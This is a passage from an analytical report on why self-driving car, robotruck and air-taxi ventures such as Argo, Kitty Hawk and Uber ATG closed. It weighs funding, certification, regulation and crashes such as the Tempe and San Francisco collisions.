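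The industry analyst Michelle Krebs, quoted in Covering Companies' *Ford moves ahead with aggressive electric vehicle goals* (2022), interpreted the closure as cost-cutting before a possible recession. Lawler told the analysts that "we are not capital constrained" and cited the $32 billion. Any finance chief would prefer to say that, but the figure supports him, and Ford was spending $50 billion on electric vehicles. The prospect of a recession might have made Ford choosier, but it does not explain why Ford cut Argo in particular.

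Farley said the search for partners was one of maybe ten factors, and that the biggest was Ford's growing confidence in its own engineers. A list of ten reasons is hard to test, and it suits a company that would rather announce a new direction than a failure. A line in Ford's written statement may be more revealing: "we won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves". If Ford could buy a finished system later, it had less to gain from funding its own for ten years.

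### The backer's decision

A simple calculation shows how delay alone can end a project. Suppose a backer expects a self-driving venture to pay off in T years, if it works at all. Let p be the probability that it works, V the payoff, and c the spending each year until then. Money that arrives later is worth less, so the backer discounts it at a yearly rate r, which reflects what the same money could earn elsewhere at similar risk. The payoff is worth p × V / (1 + r)^T today. If the spending falls at the end of each year, its total cost today is c × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r. The backer should continue as long as

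p × V / (1 + r)^T > c × [1 − (1 + r)^−T] / r

In this invented example, which does not describe Argo, a venture spends $0.5 billion a year and has a 0.3 chance of a $20 billion payoff. The discount rate is 15%.

| Years until the payoff | Expected payoff, in today's money | Spending, in today's money | Value of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $3.4 billion | $1.4 billion | +$2.0 billion |
| 6 | $2.6 billion | $1.9 billion | +$0.7 billion |
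| 8 | $2.0 billion | $2.2 billion | −$0.3 billion |
| 10 | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion | −$1.0 billion |

The technology, the market and the odds are the same in every row. A backer who expects to wait four years should keep paying, but one who expects to wait ten should stop, because a longer delay shrinks the payoff and adds to the bills.

Setting the two sides equal and solving for T gives the longest wait the backer should accept:

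T = ln(1 + r × p × V / c) / ln(1 + r)

In the example, the horizon is about 7.4 years. Halving the chance of success cuts it to 4.6 years, as does halving the payoff or doubling the yearly spending, because the three enter the formula only as p × V / c. More expensive capital has less effect. Even a drastic rise in the discount rate, from 15% to 25%, leaves a horizon of 6.2 years.

With the invented numbers, Ford's wait of a little over five years would have been worth funding. Ford must therefore have rated Argo's prospects lower than those in the example, or expected the wait to run well past five years. Farley's remarks fit either reading. The missing business model lowers the payoff, the missing breakthroughs lower the chance of success, and the depots and fleets raise the spending. The fall in technology shares in 2022 could also have raised Ford's discount rate, but with these numbers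 that alone would not be enough to end a project that had looked worthwhile.

The rule leaves out past spending, which can trap a backer. Suppose engineers say "four more years" every year. Each time, the calculation gives +$2.0 billion and the backer pays another $0.5 billion. After six years it has spent $3 billion and is still four years from a payoff. Had it known at the start that the wait would be ten years, it would never have begun. The only protection is to check the forecast against how earlier ones turned out. In 2017 Ford expected a wait of about four years, and after five years of work it expected more than five. When the expected date moves back like this, a backer has good reason to distrust the next forecast.

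The rule also helps explain what Argo's failed search for investors meant. A partner who pays half the costs and takes half the payoff halves the original backer's expected gain or loss, but doesn't turn a bad project into a good one. A backer that can afford the whole bill, as Ford could, therefore loses little if nobody wants to share it, though it does learn that others have examined the project and declined. The outside investors had no driver-assistance business to protect and none of Ford's other reasons for stopping, so their refusal suggests that Argo looked like a poor investment even without those reasons. Their refusal is weaker evidence than it would have been in 2021, because by 2022 investors were avoiding the whole industry.

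The calculation treats the backer as committed until year T, but the backer can stop as soon as the news is bad, which makes an early-stage venture worth more than the rule implies. It also assumes that delay won't shrink the payoff, although a rival that deploys first could take much of the market. Finally, it treats a company as a single decision-maker. A chief executive who cuts a self-driving programme gets the savings at once, while the rewards of keeping it would probably go to a successor, as *Is MOIA Being Shut Down?* (Herger, 2026) argues about Volkswagen. Managers in that position act as if their discount rate were higher than the company's.

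### Whether money was the binding constraint at Argo

The best evidence for the financial explanation is that other owners of much the same technology were still funding it in October 2022. GM was increasing its commitment to Cruise, and Alphabet continued to fund Waymo. Argo had already run cars without a driver in two cities, and an owner as patient as Alphabet would probably have kept funding it.

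Ford would also have kept funding Argo if the system had been two years from profitable service, which is a problem for the financial explanation. Either more patience or faster engineering would have saved Argo, so neither stands out as the binding constraint. Argo closed because Ford expected profitable service to take longer than it was willing to wait.

Ford's patience does not seem to have shrunk much since 2017. It had planned for Level 4 by 2021 and was still funding Argo in the autumn of 2022. But the expected wait had grown, which Ford attributed to the difficulty of the technology and the cost of operating a service. This supports the technological explanation. The financial explanation accounts for when the closure happened, and for why Argo closed while Waymo, with a richer and more patient owner, carried on.

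### Embark, TuSimple and MOIA

Embark Trucks, an American developer of self-driving lorries, is closer to a pure case of lost funding. It went public in November 2021 at a valuation of about $5 billion. In March 2023 it dismissed 70% of its staff and began to wind down. Its chief executive, Alex Rodrigues, told employees that the capital markets had turned against companies without revenue. Embark had no rich parent company to fund it, so the lack of outside capital hurt it much more than it hurt Ford. But Rodrigues also blamed delays at truck manufacturers, which had pushed back the date when Embark could sell its system at scale. The software company Applied Intuition bought what was left for $71 million.

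TuSimple still held hundreds of millions of dollars when it announced in December 2023 that it would close its American operations. Two years earlier, one of its trucks had driven about 80 miles through Arizona with nobody aboard, a much longer run than Starsky's. In October 2022 the company's board fired the chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, after an internal inquiry found that employees had shared confidential information with Hydron, a truck start-up that operated mainly in China. American authorities were reportedly investigating the relationship, and the truck manufacturer Navistar ended its partnership with TuSimple that December. TuSimple has since moved into animation and video games. None of the four explanations covers this case well. TuSimple's troubles came from disputes over control of the company and over national security, which a bigger budget or a better truck would not obviously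 have settled.

Volkswagen may be repeating the pattern at Argo. When it left Argo, Volkswagen kept its plan to let customers book self-driving ID. Buzz vans in Hamburg in 2025 through MOIA, its ride-service subsidiary, and turned to Mobileye for the driving system. Volkswagen missed that date, and in July 2026 MOIA was giving free test rides in Hamburg with safety operators in the vans (Popa, 2026, *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*). Argo had passed that stage in Miami and Austin four years earlier.

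In 2025, Volkswagen began looking for others to share the cost. electrive's *VW could sell parts of its robotaxi unit* (2025) relayed a report in the German business monthly manager magazin that Volkswagen was considering a large capital increase and the sale of a minority stake. All About Industries quotes Blume as hoping to win 5% to 10% of the autonomous driving market, and cites a McKinsey estimate that sales in Europe and the United States will reach $300 billion to $400 billion by 2035. Together, these figures imply $15 billion to $40 billion in yearly sales. Investors who stay away despite that potential presumably doubt that MOIA will reach such sales, or expect it to take too long. MOIA has also asked for public money, arguing that Germany will be short of up to 120,000 bus drivers by 2030, according to heise's *Stopping driver shortage*.

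In September 2026 manager magazin reported that the search for investors had failed for the time being, after the last two candidates, Uber and Lyft, dropped out. Pohlmann (2026) notes in *VW-Zukunft made in Osnabrück?* that this is not yet the end of MOIA, but that Volkswagen must now decide whether, and for how long, to pay for the development alone. Herger, a persistent critic of the project, expects it to be closed or sold. He suggests that investors may have refused because, among other reasons, MOIA does not own its driving system and Volkswagen meant to use the proceeds to support its own balance sheet. The second reason is doubtful, because a capital increase of the kind electrive described would put new money into MOIA itself.

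In April 2026 Volkswagen Group announced, in *MOIA America to deploy autonomous ID. Buzz vehicles on the Uber platform*, a fleet of more than 100 test vans in Los Angeles, with human operators aboard, and rides through Uber's app from late 2026. Uber was willing to sell MOIA's rides but, if manager magazin is right, not to pay for the years of development before them.

Volkswagen's latest moves suggest that it too wants more of the technology from outside. In October Der Spiegel reported that Volkswagen would work with Wayve on automated driving. Herger (2026), in *Wayve In, Mobileye Out?*, took this to mean that Wayve would replace Mobileye and that the switch would set MOIA back. But according to Der Spiegel's headline, the supplier that lost out was the chip company Nvidia, so the effect on MOIA is unclear. Volkswagen may also earn money from robotaxis as a manufacturer. In November the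 American company May Mobility announced plans to put more than 10,000 self-driving ID. Buzz vans on the road worldwide by the end of 2031, according to *May Mobility lässt 10.000 ID. Buzz zu Robotaxis umbauen* (2026).

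## The case that regulation stood in the way

A slow regulator can lengthen a backer's wait just as slow engineering can. In the invented example used for Argo, the venture was worth continuing with six years to go but not with eight, so a two-year permit delay would have closed it even if its vehicles worked. Aviation offers the strongest evidence for this explanation, because no company may sell routine passenger flights in an aircraft without type certification. Kitty Hawk complained about this while it was still in business.

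### Flyer, Cora and Heaviside

Sebastian Thrun, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, founded Kitty Hawk in 2010 with Larry Page's money. In 2017 the company showed the public its first aircraft, Flyer, a one-seat electric machine that took off from water and was steered with a joystick. Its starting limits were 20 miles per hour and 10 feet above the surface, according to *You Can Pilot Larry Page's New Flying Car* (Corbett, 2018). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) classed Flyer as an ultralight, so riders didn't need a pilot's licence and Kitty Hawk didn't need type certification. By the time the company cancelled Flyer in June 2020, it had built 111 of them and made more than 25,000 flights, some with nobody aboard, according to *Kitty Hawk Ends Flyer* (eVTOL News, 2020). More than 75 people had flown one.

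In March 2018 Kitty Hawk unveiled Cora, a two-seat aircraft designed as an air taxi that took off vertically and flew itself. Kitty Hawk gave its cruising speed as 110 miles per hour at about 3,000 feet. The public saw its tests only on video, according to Gizmodo's *Air Taxi Company Kittyhawk Calls It Quits*. The company complained that "a path to certifying an air taxi for everyday use just didn't exist" (Meyer 2018, *Say Hello to Cora, the New Flying Taxi*), so it took Cora to New Zealand, where it said it was working with the government on a commercial service. In 2019 Cora passed to Wisk, Kitty Hawk's joint venture with Boeing, and Boeing later invested $450 million in Wisk.

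That left Heaviside, a quiet single-seat aircraft with a top speed of 180 miles per hour, according to GeekWire. Kitty Hawk wanted to bring the cost of a trip below $1 a mile, which would have undercut ride-hailing cars. The US Air Force approved Heaviside in July 2021, but only for flights with nobody aboard, and that December an Air Force Reserve captain flew it by remote control, according to Aviation Week. The approval let the Air Force pay Kitty Hawk for test flights. New Atlas' *Heaviside becomes fourth eVTOL to receive military airworthiness approval* describes such approvals as a way to get aircraft into some kind of service long before civil certification. The emergency medical company Falck was also considering Heaviside for reaching badly injured patients. But Kitty Hawk had already halted the project when it announced its closure in September 2022.

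### How an aircraft gets type certification

Type certification applies to one exact design. The company and the regulator first agree which safety rules apply to the aircraft, then what evidence will show that it meets each rule. The company writes detailed plans for producing that evidence, then carries out the tests and analysis on parts and aircraft that match the final design. Finally, the regulator's own pilots fly the aircraft, and the regulator issues a certificate if it accepts the results.

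For example, a rule might require that a fire in one battery cell not bring down an electric aircraft. The company and the regulator might agree on a test in which the company sets one cell alight and shows that the fire doesn't spread. The company then has to build the battery exactly as it would for sale, run the test with the regulator watching and document the result. If it later changes the spacing of the cells to save weight, it may have to repeat the test. Thousands of requirements, from the propellers to the flight software, go through the same process. The company also needs separate approvals to manufacture the aircraft in volume and to run an airline.

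A prototype can fly with almost none of the certification work done, because the FAA lets experimental aircraft fly on much weaker evidence, usually with only a test pilot or nobody aboard. A prototype flight shows that the aircraft can fly, but the company can still change the design afterwards, and certification requires evidence about how often the final design would fail.

A failure that would destroy an airliner must be expected no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and the European regulator applies the same figure to air taxis that carry paying passengers. The calculation that Kalra and Paddock made for cars also works here. A company would have to fly about 3 billion hours without such a failure to show with 95% confidence that its aircraft meets this standard, which would take 100 aircraft about 3,400 years of continuous flying. Companies instead test components and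 calculate the odds that several would fail together, and most of the certification effort goes into making those calculations believable.

Flyer's 25,000 flights were weak evidence by this standard, though a large number for a start-up. Even without a single failure, they would only have ruled out a failure rate above about one in 8,300 flights. At that rate, a fleet of 100 air taxis each making 20 flights a day would have a failure about every four days.

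### Whether certification closed Kitty Hawk

Kitty Hawk's complaint in 2018 was at least partly right. The FAA had rules for aeroplanes and helicopters, but no settled rules for an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like an aeroplane. It was still changing its approach in May 2022, four months before the closure, when it decided to treat winged air taxis as a special class instead of as small aeroplanes. It finished the rules for training their pilots in October 2024. Those rules were for aircraft with a pilot on board, and Cora and Heaviside were not designed to carry one, so Kitty Hawk's route to approval was longer and less certain than most of its rivals'.

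China took less time to certify a similar aircraft. In October 2023 its regulator approved EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat pilotless air taxi made for short trips. This is probably the best evidence that a regulator's choices mattered, since a government was able to approve a small pilotless aircraft about a year after Kitty Hawk shut down.

The rest of the evidence suggests that the regulator was not to blame. New Zealand's government welcomed Cora, but Kitty Hawk didn't start a commercial service there either. Flyer failed even though it didn't need certification. Thrun said of it that "we could not find a path to a viable business", according to Engadget's *Kitty Hawk moves on from its original flying car project*. Flyer is an imperfect test because Kitty Hawk avoided certification by accepting the American limits on ultralights, which can carry only one person, for recreation, and cannot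 fly over towns. Those limits ruled out a taxi service. Still, Kitty Hawk could legally offer Flyer to customers, and it could not find enough of them.

Reports from inside Kitty Hawk are mostly about its products and management. In 2019 Forbes reported insiders' claims that the company had taken shortcuts, such as taping battery packs together instead of putting fire barriers between the cells. At least one aircraft caught fire overnight at the factory, according to Plane & Pilot's *Going Direct*, which summarises the Forbes story. Even with a faster regulator, a battery built that way would have had trouble passing a fire test.

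Two years later, Forbes reported that the company had dropped Damon Vander Lind, one of its key engineers, after months of argument over strategy. Page and Thrun wanted a larger Heaviside that would carry two passengers and fly itself, with a remote pilot as backup. Vander Lind thought this was "too risky", according to Engadget's *Larry Page's air taxi startup loses one of its key designers*. Forbes' sources also accused him of being hostile to staff at times. A company can't certify a design it hasn't chosen, and Kitty Hawk had already moved from a water-borne hobby craft to a two-seat taxi to a one-seat aircraft. A year before it closed, its leaders wanted to change the design again.

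In its last months, Kitty Hawk had gone back to research and development, with Page more closely involved, according to a Business Insider account excerpted in Slashdot's *Flying Car Startup Kitty Hawk Is Winding Down*. The Washington Times attributed the remark that the company "couldn't see a way forward" to an employee, but in the excerpt those are Business Insider's own words, and the employee speaks only about severance pay. The Washington Times also mentioned competition from Archer Aviation and Joby Aviation, two American air-taxi developers that faced the same regulator and kept going.

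Certification may still have mattered. A backer who expects ten more years of work before the first paying passenger has less reason to continue, and Page may have thought this way. But Kitty Hawk seems to have closed before it settled on a product to certify, so faster approval alone would probably not have saved it.

### Joby, Archer and Wisk in late 2026

Four years after Kitty Hawk closed, its main American rivals still don't have type certification. In July 2026 Joby said it was on track to begin commercial flights by the end of the year, according to Aviation Week's *Joby ‘On Track’ For Commercial Flights By Year’s End*. These would have been limited flights under an FAA pilot programme that lets companies operate before full certification. By November both Joby and Archer had moved their first American passenger flights to 2027 (Ryan 2026, *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations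 to 2027*). Joby has passed several certification tests but has not said when it expects its certificate. In the first half of 2027 it expects to do more of its own test flights and to train FAA pilots, who will then evaluate the aircraft in flight.

Archer's aircraft, Midnight, has an FAA certificate for demonstration flights in Los Angeles with a pilot aboard, but for now it must use a runway. Archer has not yet flown it with a pilot from a vertical take-off into forward flight on its wings. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO sets year-end target for piloted transition flight* (2026) calls this the hardest technical hurdle before certification work gets serious. Archer hopes to do it by the end of December. Regulation isn't holding up that step, so at least part of Archer's delay comes from the engineering.

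Wisk is further behind. Its sixth-generation aircraft, a pilotless four-seater, first flew in December 2025 (AIN, *Archer To Acquire Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid from Boeing*, 2026), more than seven years after Kitty Hawk unveiled Cora. Boeing sold Wisk to Archer, along with the drone maker Insitu and the airspace software company SkyGrid, in a deal that closed in early December 2026. Boeing received almost 20% of Archer and kept access to Wisk's autonomous flight technology (Browning, *Archer completes acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu and SkyGrid*, 2026).

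### When approval takes longer than the money lasts

Waiting to start paid service is expensive for Archer, which lost $274.6 million in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $5.1 million, according to EconoTimes' *Archer Reports $274.6 Million Third-Quarter Loss on $5.1 Million Revenue* (2026). At that rate, each further year before paid service would add about $1.1 billion in losses, though not all of that would be cash. Archer's chief executive, Adam Goldstein, wants revenue from Insitu to "meaningfully offset" the cost of bringing Midnight to market, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Archer Aviation CEO* (2026). Insitu brings in a little over $200 million a year, which would cover about a fifth of the annual loss even if Insitu had no costs.

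Two German air-taxi developers ran out of money before their aircraft were certified. Lilium, which was building an electric jet, filed for insolvency in October 2024 after the German government declined to back a loan, and stopped work that December. Volocopter filed for insolvency at the end of that month. It had hoped to carry passengers at the Paris Olympics that summer but didn't get its certificate in time. Both companies had flown prototypes for years. New owners later bought Volocopter's business and Lilium's patents.

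These cases fit the regulatory explanation better than Kitty Hawk does, since both companies had settled on a design and were working through certification when they ran out of money. A shorter process might have saved them, but it is hard to say how much of the delay the regulator caused, because a company that takes longer to finish its aircraft also takes longer to certify it. Lilium, for example, had not yet flown its jet with a person aboard. Even without a regulator, both companies would have needed to do much of the same testing to satisfy insurers and passengers.

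### Who regulates a driverless car

American car companies don't need a regulator's approval to sell a new model. They certify for themselves that it meets federal safety standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which investigates afterwards if it has doubts. The states decide who may drive, and so whether a car may drive with nobody in it and whether it may carry paying passengers. California requires permits from both its Department of Motor Vehicles and its Public Utilities Commission. Florida and Texas, where Starsky and Argo ran their vehicles with nobody at the wheel, were much less demanding.

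Regulators wrote the federal vehicle standards with human drivers in mind. The brake standard, for example, states that "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". An ordinary car fitted with sensors and computers still has the pedal, so it meets the standard without special permission. Waymo's current fleet complies this way, according to TTNews' *Amazon’s Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. The cars and trucks that Starsky, ATG, Argo and Cruise had on the road did too, so federal vehicle rules don't explain why those four ventures ended.

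Cruise comes closest to an exception. It had developed the Origin, a robotaxi without a steering wheel or pedals, which it hoped would be cheaper to run. GM asked NHTSA for an exemption for the Origin in 2022 and still had no decision in July 2024, when it shelved the vehicle, citing regulatory uncertainty and the lower cost of a car based on the Chevrolet Bolt. Cruise lost a vehicle it had spent years developing, but it could carry on with the Bolt. California's suspension of Cruise's permits, which followed a crash, was far more damaging.

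State rules could still slow broad deployment, because a company that wants to operate everywhere has to satisfy every state. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that this "patchwork" has stifled innovation for years. The agency is paying for a three-year, $5 million project to speed up the first national performance standards for automated driving. The patchwork arguably helped ventures at the stage Starsky and Argo had reached, since they could choose the states with the lightest rules. Neither had run out of places where it could legally operate.

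### Zoox's exemption and Tesla's Cybercab

Companies that leave out the steering wheel face a harder problem, and Amazon's Zoox spent four years on it. In 2022 Zoox self-certified that its robotaxi, which has no manual controls, met existing federal standards. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the two disagreed for about two years until Zoox agreed to apply for an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). NHTSA first exempted Zoox for demonstrations only, provided the company removed or covered every statement that its vehicles met those standards.

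The commercial exemption took longer. NHTSA has to publish a company's application and invite public comments before it announces a decision. It put Zoox's application out for comment in March 2026, and on 30 July it announced that Zoox could deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years from 31 July 2026. NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption* exempts Zoox from parts of eight standards, which cover windscreen defrosting and wiping, lights, rear visibility, brakes, glass, and occupant protection in a crash. NHTSA granted the exemption on the ground that Zoox's robotaxi was at least as safe overall as a car that met every standard. It also kept control over how Zoox uses the vehicles, through authorisations that it can widen as the technology matures.

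The rules delayed Zoox by years but did not end it, because Amazon could fund the wait. A venture with Starsky's finances could not have lasted that long. Zoox is also capped at 5,000 vehicles over two years, which is enough to run a service in several cities but far too few for broad deployment.

Tesla, which wants to build millions of robotaxis, has tried to avoid the cap. On 3 September 2026 it began selling rides in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had self-certified that the car meets every federal standard, as Zoox did in 2022. NHTSA opened an investigation the day the rides began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) lists about 1,000 vehicles and says the agency will examine whether Tesla certified the Cybercab by deciding that some standards don't apply to it.

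A week later the agency sent Tesla 21 questions to answer under oath, including how a car without a foot control could meet the brake standard. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got about four, and answered by the deadline of 30 October. It marked the whole answer confidential, so the public doesn't know its argument (Rivers 2026, *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*). Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, called the investigation "an indication that NHTSA is super frustrated with Tesla" (Bode 2026, *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards*). She said the Zoox case had made clear that the agency expects companies to apply for exemptions.

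Tesla may be betting that the standards will change before the investigation ends. NHTSA has begun rewriting eight of them, including those on brake pedals, wipers and mirrors, and says companies may not need exemptions once it has finished. The existing standards stay in force until then. If NHTSA accepts Tesla's reading, Tesla can build as many Cybercabs as it likes, while Zoox, which followed the agency's preferred route, stays limited to 2,500 vehicles a year.

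## The case that crashes, liability and lost trust ended them

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The fourth explanation is that a venture with working cars and a rich owner can lose its business through one bad accident. This can apply to at most two of the five closures, Uber's ATG and Cruise, which each had a crash that made national news, because crashes don't figure in the accounts of how Starsky, Argo or Kitty Hawk ended.

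A crash can cost a company money in three ways, and the sums differ enormously. The company may owe damages to the injured person or the family. Courts and agencies may penalize it for breaking a law or a reporting rule. Regulators, backers and the public may withdraw their permission or trust, which stops the cars while the company keeps paying its engineers. Only damages and penalties are liability in the legal sense, though people tend to use the word for all three.

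### ATG before the Tempe crash

Uber set up ATG in Pittsburgh in 2015. By early 2018 it employed more than 1,000 people, and its test centre in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, had 40 cars and 254 operators to sit in them. These figures come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

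In one week of March 2017, ATG's operators took over from its self-driving cars about once every 0.8 miles, according to internal documents reported by Morris (2017). Engineers use the term "disengagement" for when a human takes over or the system stops driving. The count included takeovers for seemingly minor problems, such as a car misreading lane markings.

Until the autumn of 2017, each ATG car carried two people. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. ATG then gave the person in the driver's seat a tablet for the notes and removed the second person, which let it put more cars on the road.

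Days before the crash, an ATG operations manager named Robbie Miller warned executives and lawyers in writing that "cars are routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to Fortune (2018). His figures, reported by Smart Cities Dive, were one collision every 15,000 miles and one operator takeover every one to three miles. He also described a car that had driven on the pavement, and complained that ATG had not investigated such incidents promptly. He blamed partly the technology and partly the "poor behaviour" of operators, according to the BBC's *Uber told self-drive cars unsafe days before accident*.

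ATG's own records list 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and March 2018, about two a month, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. According to The Robot Report, Miller described a higher rate, writing that a car was damaged "nearly every other day in February", or about 14 times that month. He may have included damage done while people were driving, or ATG's records may have missed minor knocks.

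### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the Tempe cars, a modified Volvo XC90, was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test loop with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road where there was no crosswalk. It was dark, but there were street lights.

The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The NTSB's timeline shows how the software classified her from then on.

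| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path, or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and driving along the next lane |
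| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, too late to steer around; the software holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's lane; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |
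| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Vasquez takes the wheel |

The car slowed slightly before the impact only because it was approaching a right turn. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after it hit Herzberg, who died at the scene.

The software used an object's type and earlier positions to predict where the object would go. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but after each reclassification the software treated her as an object with no history of movement. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because ATG's design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

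ATG had also restricted automatic braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When the software detected an emergency, it waited one second before braking while it checked the hazard. The operator could take over during that second, but got no alert. After that, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within set limits on braking force. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, leaving the rest to the operator.

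Without the restriction, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 14 mph instead of 39, by a rough calculation. Police worked out that the Volvo could brake on that road at an average of 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. At that rate it would stop from 43 mph in about 68 feet, and it was about 73 feet from Herzberg when the software recognised the emergency. The estimate of 14 mph allows 0.2 seconds for the brakes to reach full force.

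The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but ATG's system switched it off whenever it was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. The automatic braking prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

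Vasquez was the last safeguard, and her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and 23 times in the last three minutes. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Four days later, a police officer driving the same car at night could see a colleague standing near Herzberg's path from 637 feet away.

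The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It found that ATG had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators weakly and doing too little about automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. ATG had no safety division and no dedicated safety manager. Its cars had cameras pointing at the operators, and in ten months it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, but managers seldom checked the footage. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's.

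The crash happened in a common situation, not one from the reliability tail. ATG's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The software could not handle such pedestrians properly, and ATG relied on one operator to make up for it. ATG fixed that particular fault within months. When it simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

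### What the crash cost Uber

Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test programme, according to Fortune (2019). Uber did not publish the amount of the settlement. The criminal case went to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of a neighbouring county, because the local office had a prior working relationship with Uber. Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

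The interruption to testing hurt ATG much more. ATG stopped self-driving tests in every city the day after the crash, and a week later Arizona's governor ordered the state to suspend ATG's testing there. ATG returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, nine months after the crash. It limited itself to a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car, and was still keeping to those limits in November 2019. In September 2020 it was running fewer than 10 cars a week on public roads in Pittsburgh and Washington, according to BNN Bloomberg (2020), compared with the 40 it had once kept in Tempe alone.

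The same report gives ATG's spending as about $500 million a year. If ATG spent at that rate in 2018, it spent about $375 million during the nine months without road tests. Its engineers were still working, so Uber did not waste all of that money, but even a tenth of it would be a very large settlement for one death.

### Why Uber sold ATG

In September 2020 The Information reported that, after five years and about $2.5 billion, ATG's car couldn't drive more than half a mile without a problem. A manager in the unit had written to Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, that the car "struggles with simple routes and simple maneuvers". According to Gizmodo's account of the article, ATG's leaders had hoped that by the autumn of 2019 the car would go 10 miles between bad experiences. ATG also failed to get a car to shuttle employees the one mile between its two Pittsburgh offices. The software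 leaders said they had given up because the route wouldn't help them with others, while other managers saw the failure as a sign that ATG couldn't do the job. One person who had worked on the cars thought they were better than the data indicated.

The drop from 0.8 miles in 2017 to half a mile in 2020 doesn't necessarily mean performance got worse. The 2017 figure counts takeovers by the operator, while the 2020 figure counts problems, which may include rough driving that nobody had to correct. Together with Miller's, these figures suggest that ATG was a long way from removing the operator both before and after the crash.

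The crash may have been one reason for the slow progress, since ATG tested much less afterwards. But it did not stop ATG from raising its $1 billion from outside investors about a year after Herzberg's death. Chapman and Hull reported that by late 2020 ATG was set to run out of money by the end of 2021. SoftBank, the venture capital firm Benchmark and other Uber investors had spent months privately urging Khosrowshahi to reconsider the programme because of its cost and long timetable. He was also cutting other loss-making projects so that Uber could turn a profit in 2021.

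When Uber sold its self-driving business to Aurora that December, it also invested $400 million in the buyer. Sellers normally receive money, as Peers pointed out in *Uber's Costly Exit From Self-Driving Car Business*. In return, Uber got a stake in Aurora, and Khosrowshahi and a second Uber representative were to join Aurora's board. The two companies would also work together on launching self-driving vehicles on Uber's network, according to Uber's *Form 8-K* (2020), its notice of the deal to investors.

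Uber, ATG's other investors and ATG's staff received Aurora shares worth about $4 billion. Uber bought $400 million of those shares with new cash, so Aurora paid about $3.6 billion for ATG itself, about half the $7.25 billion at which investors had valued it the year before. The valuation fell long after the crash and shortly after the reports of poor driving. Aurora planned to have the combined team work on trucks first, which suggests that it wanted ATG's engineers more than its robotaxi.

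Without the crash, ATG would have had nine more months of full testing and probably a better car by 2020. But it would still have been spending about $500 million a year with no date for removing the operator. Reliability and cost therefore seem to explain the sale better than the crash does.

### The San Francisco collision

At about 9:29pm on 2 October 2023, a woman stepped into a crosswalk in central San Francisco against a red light and paused in the road. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved again with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

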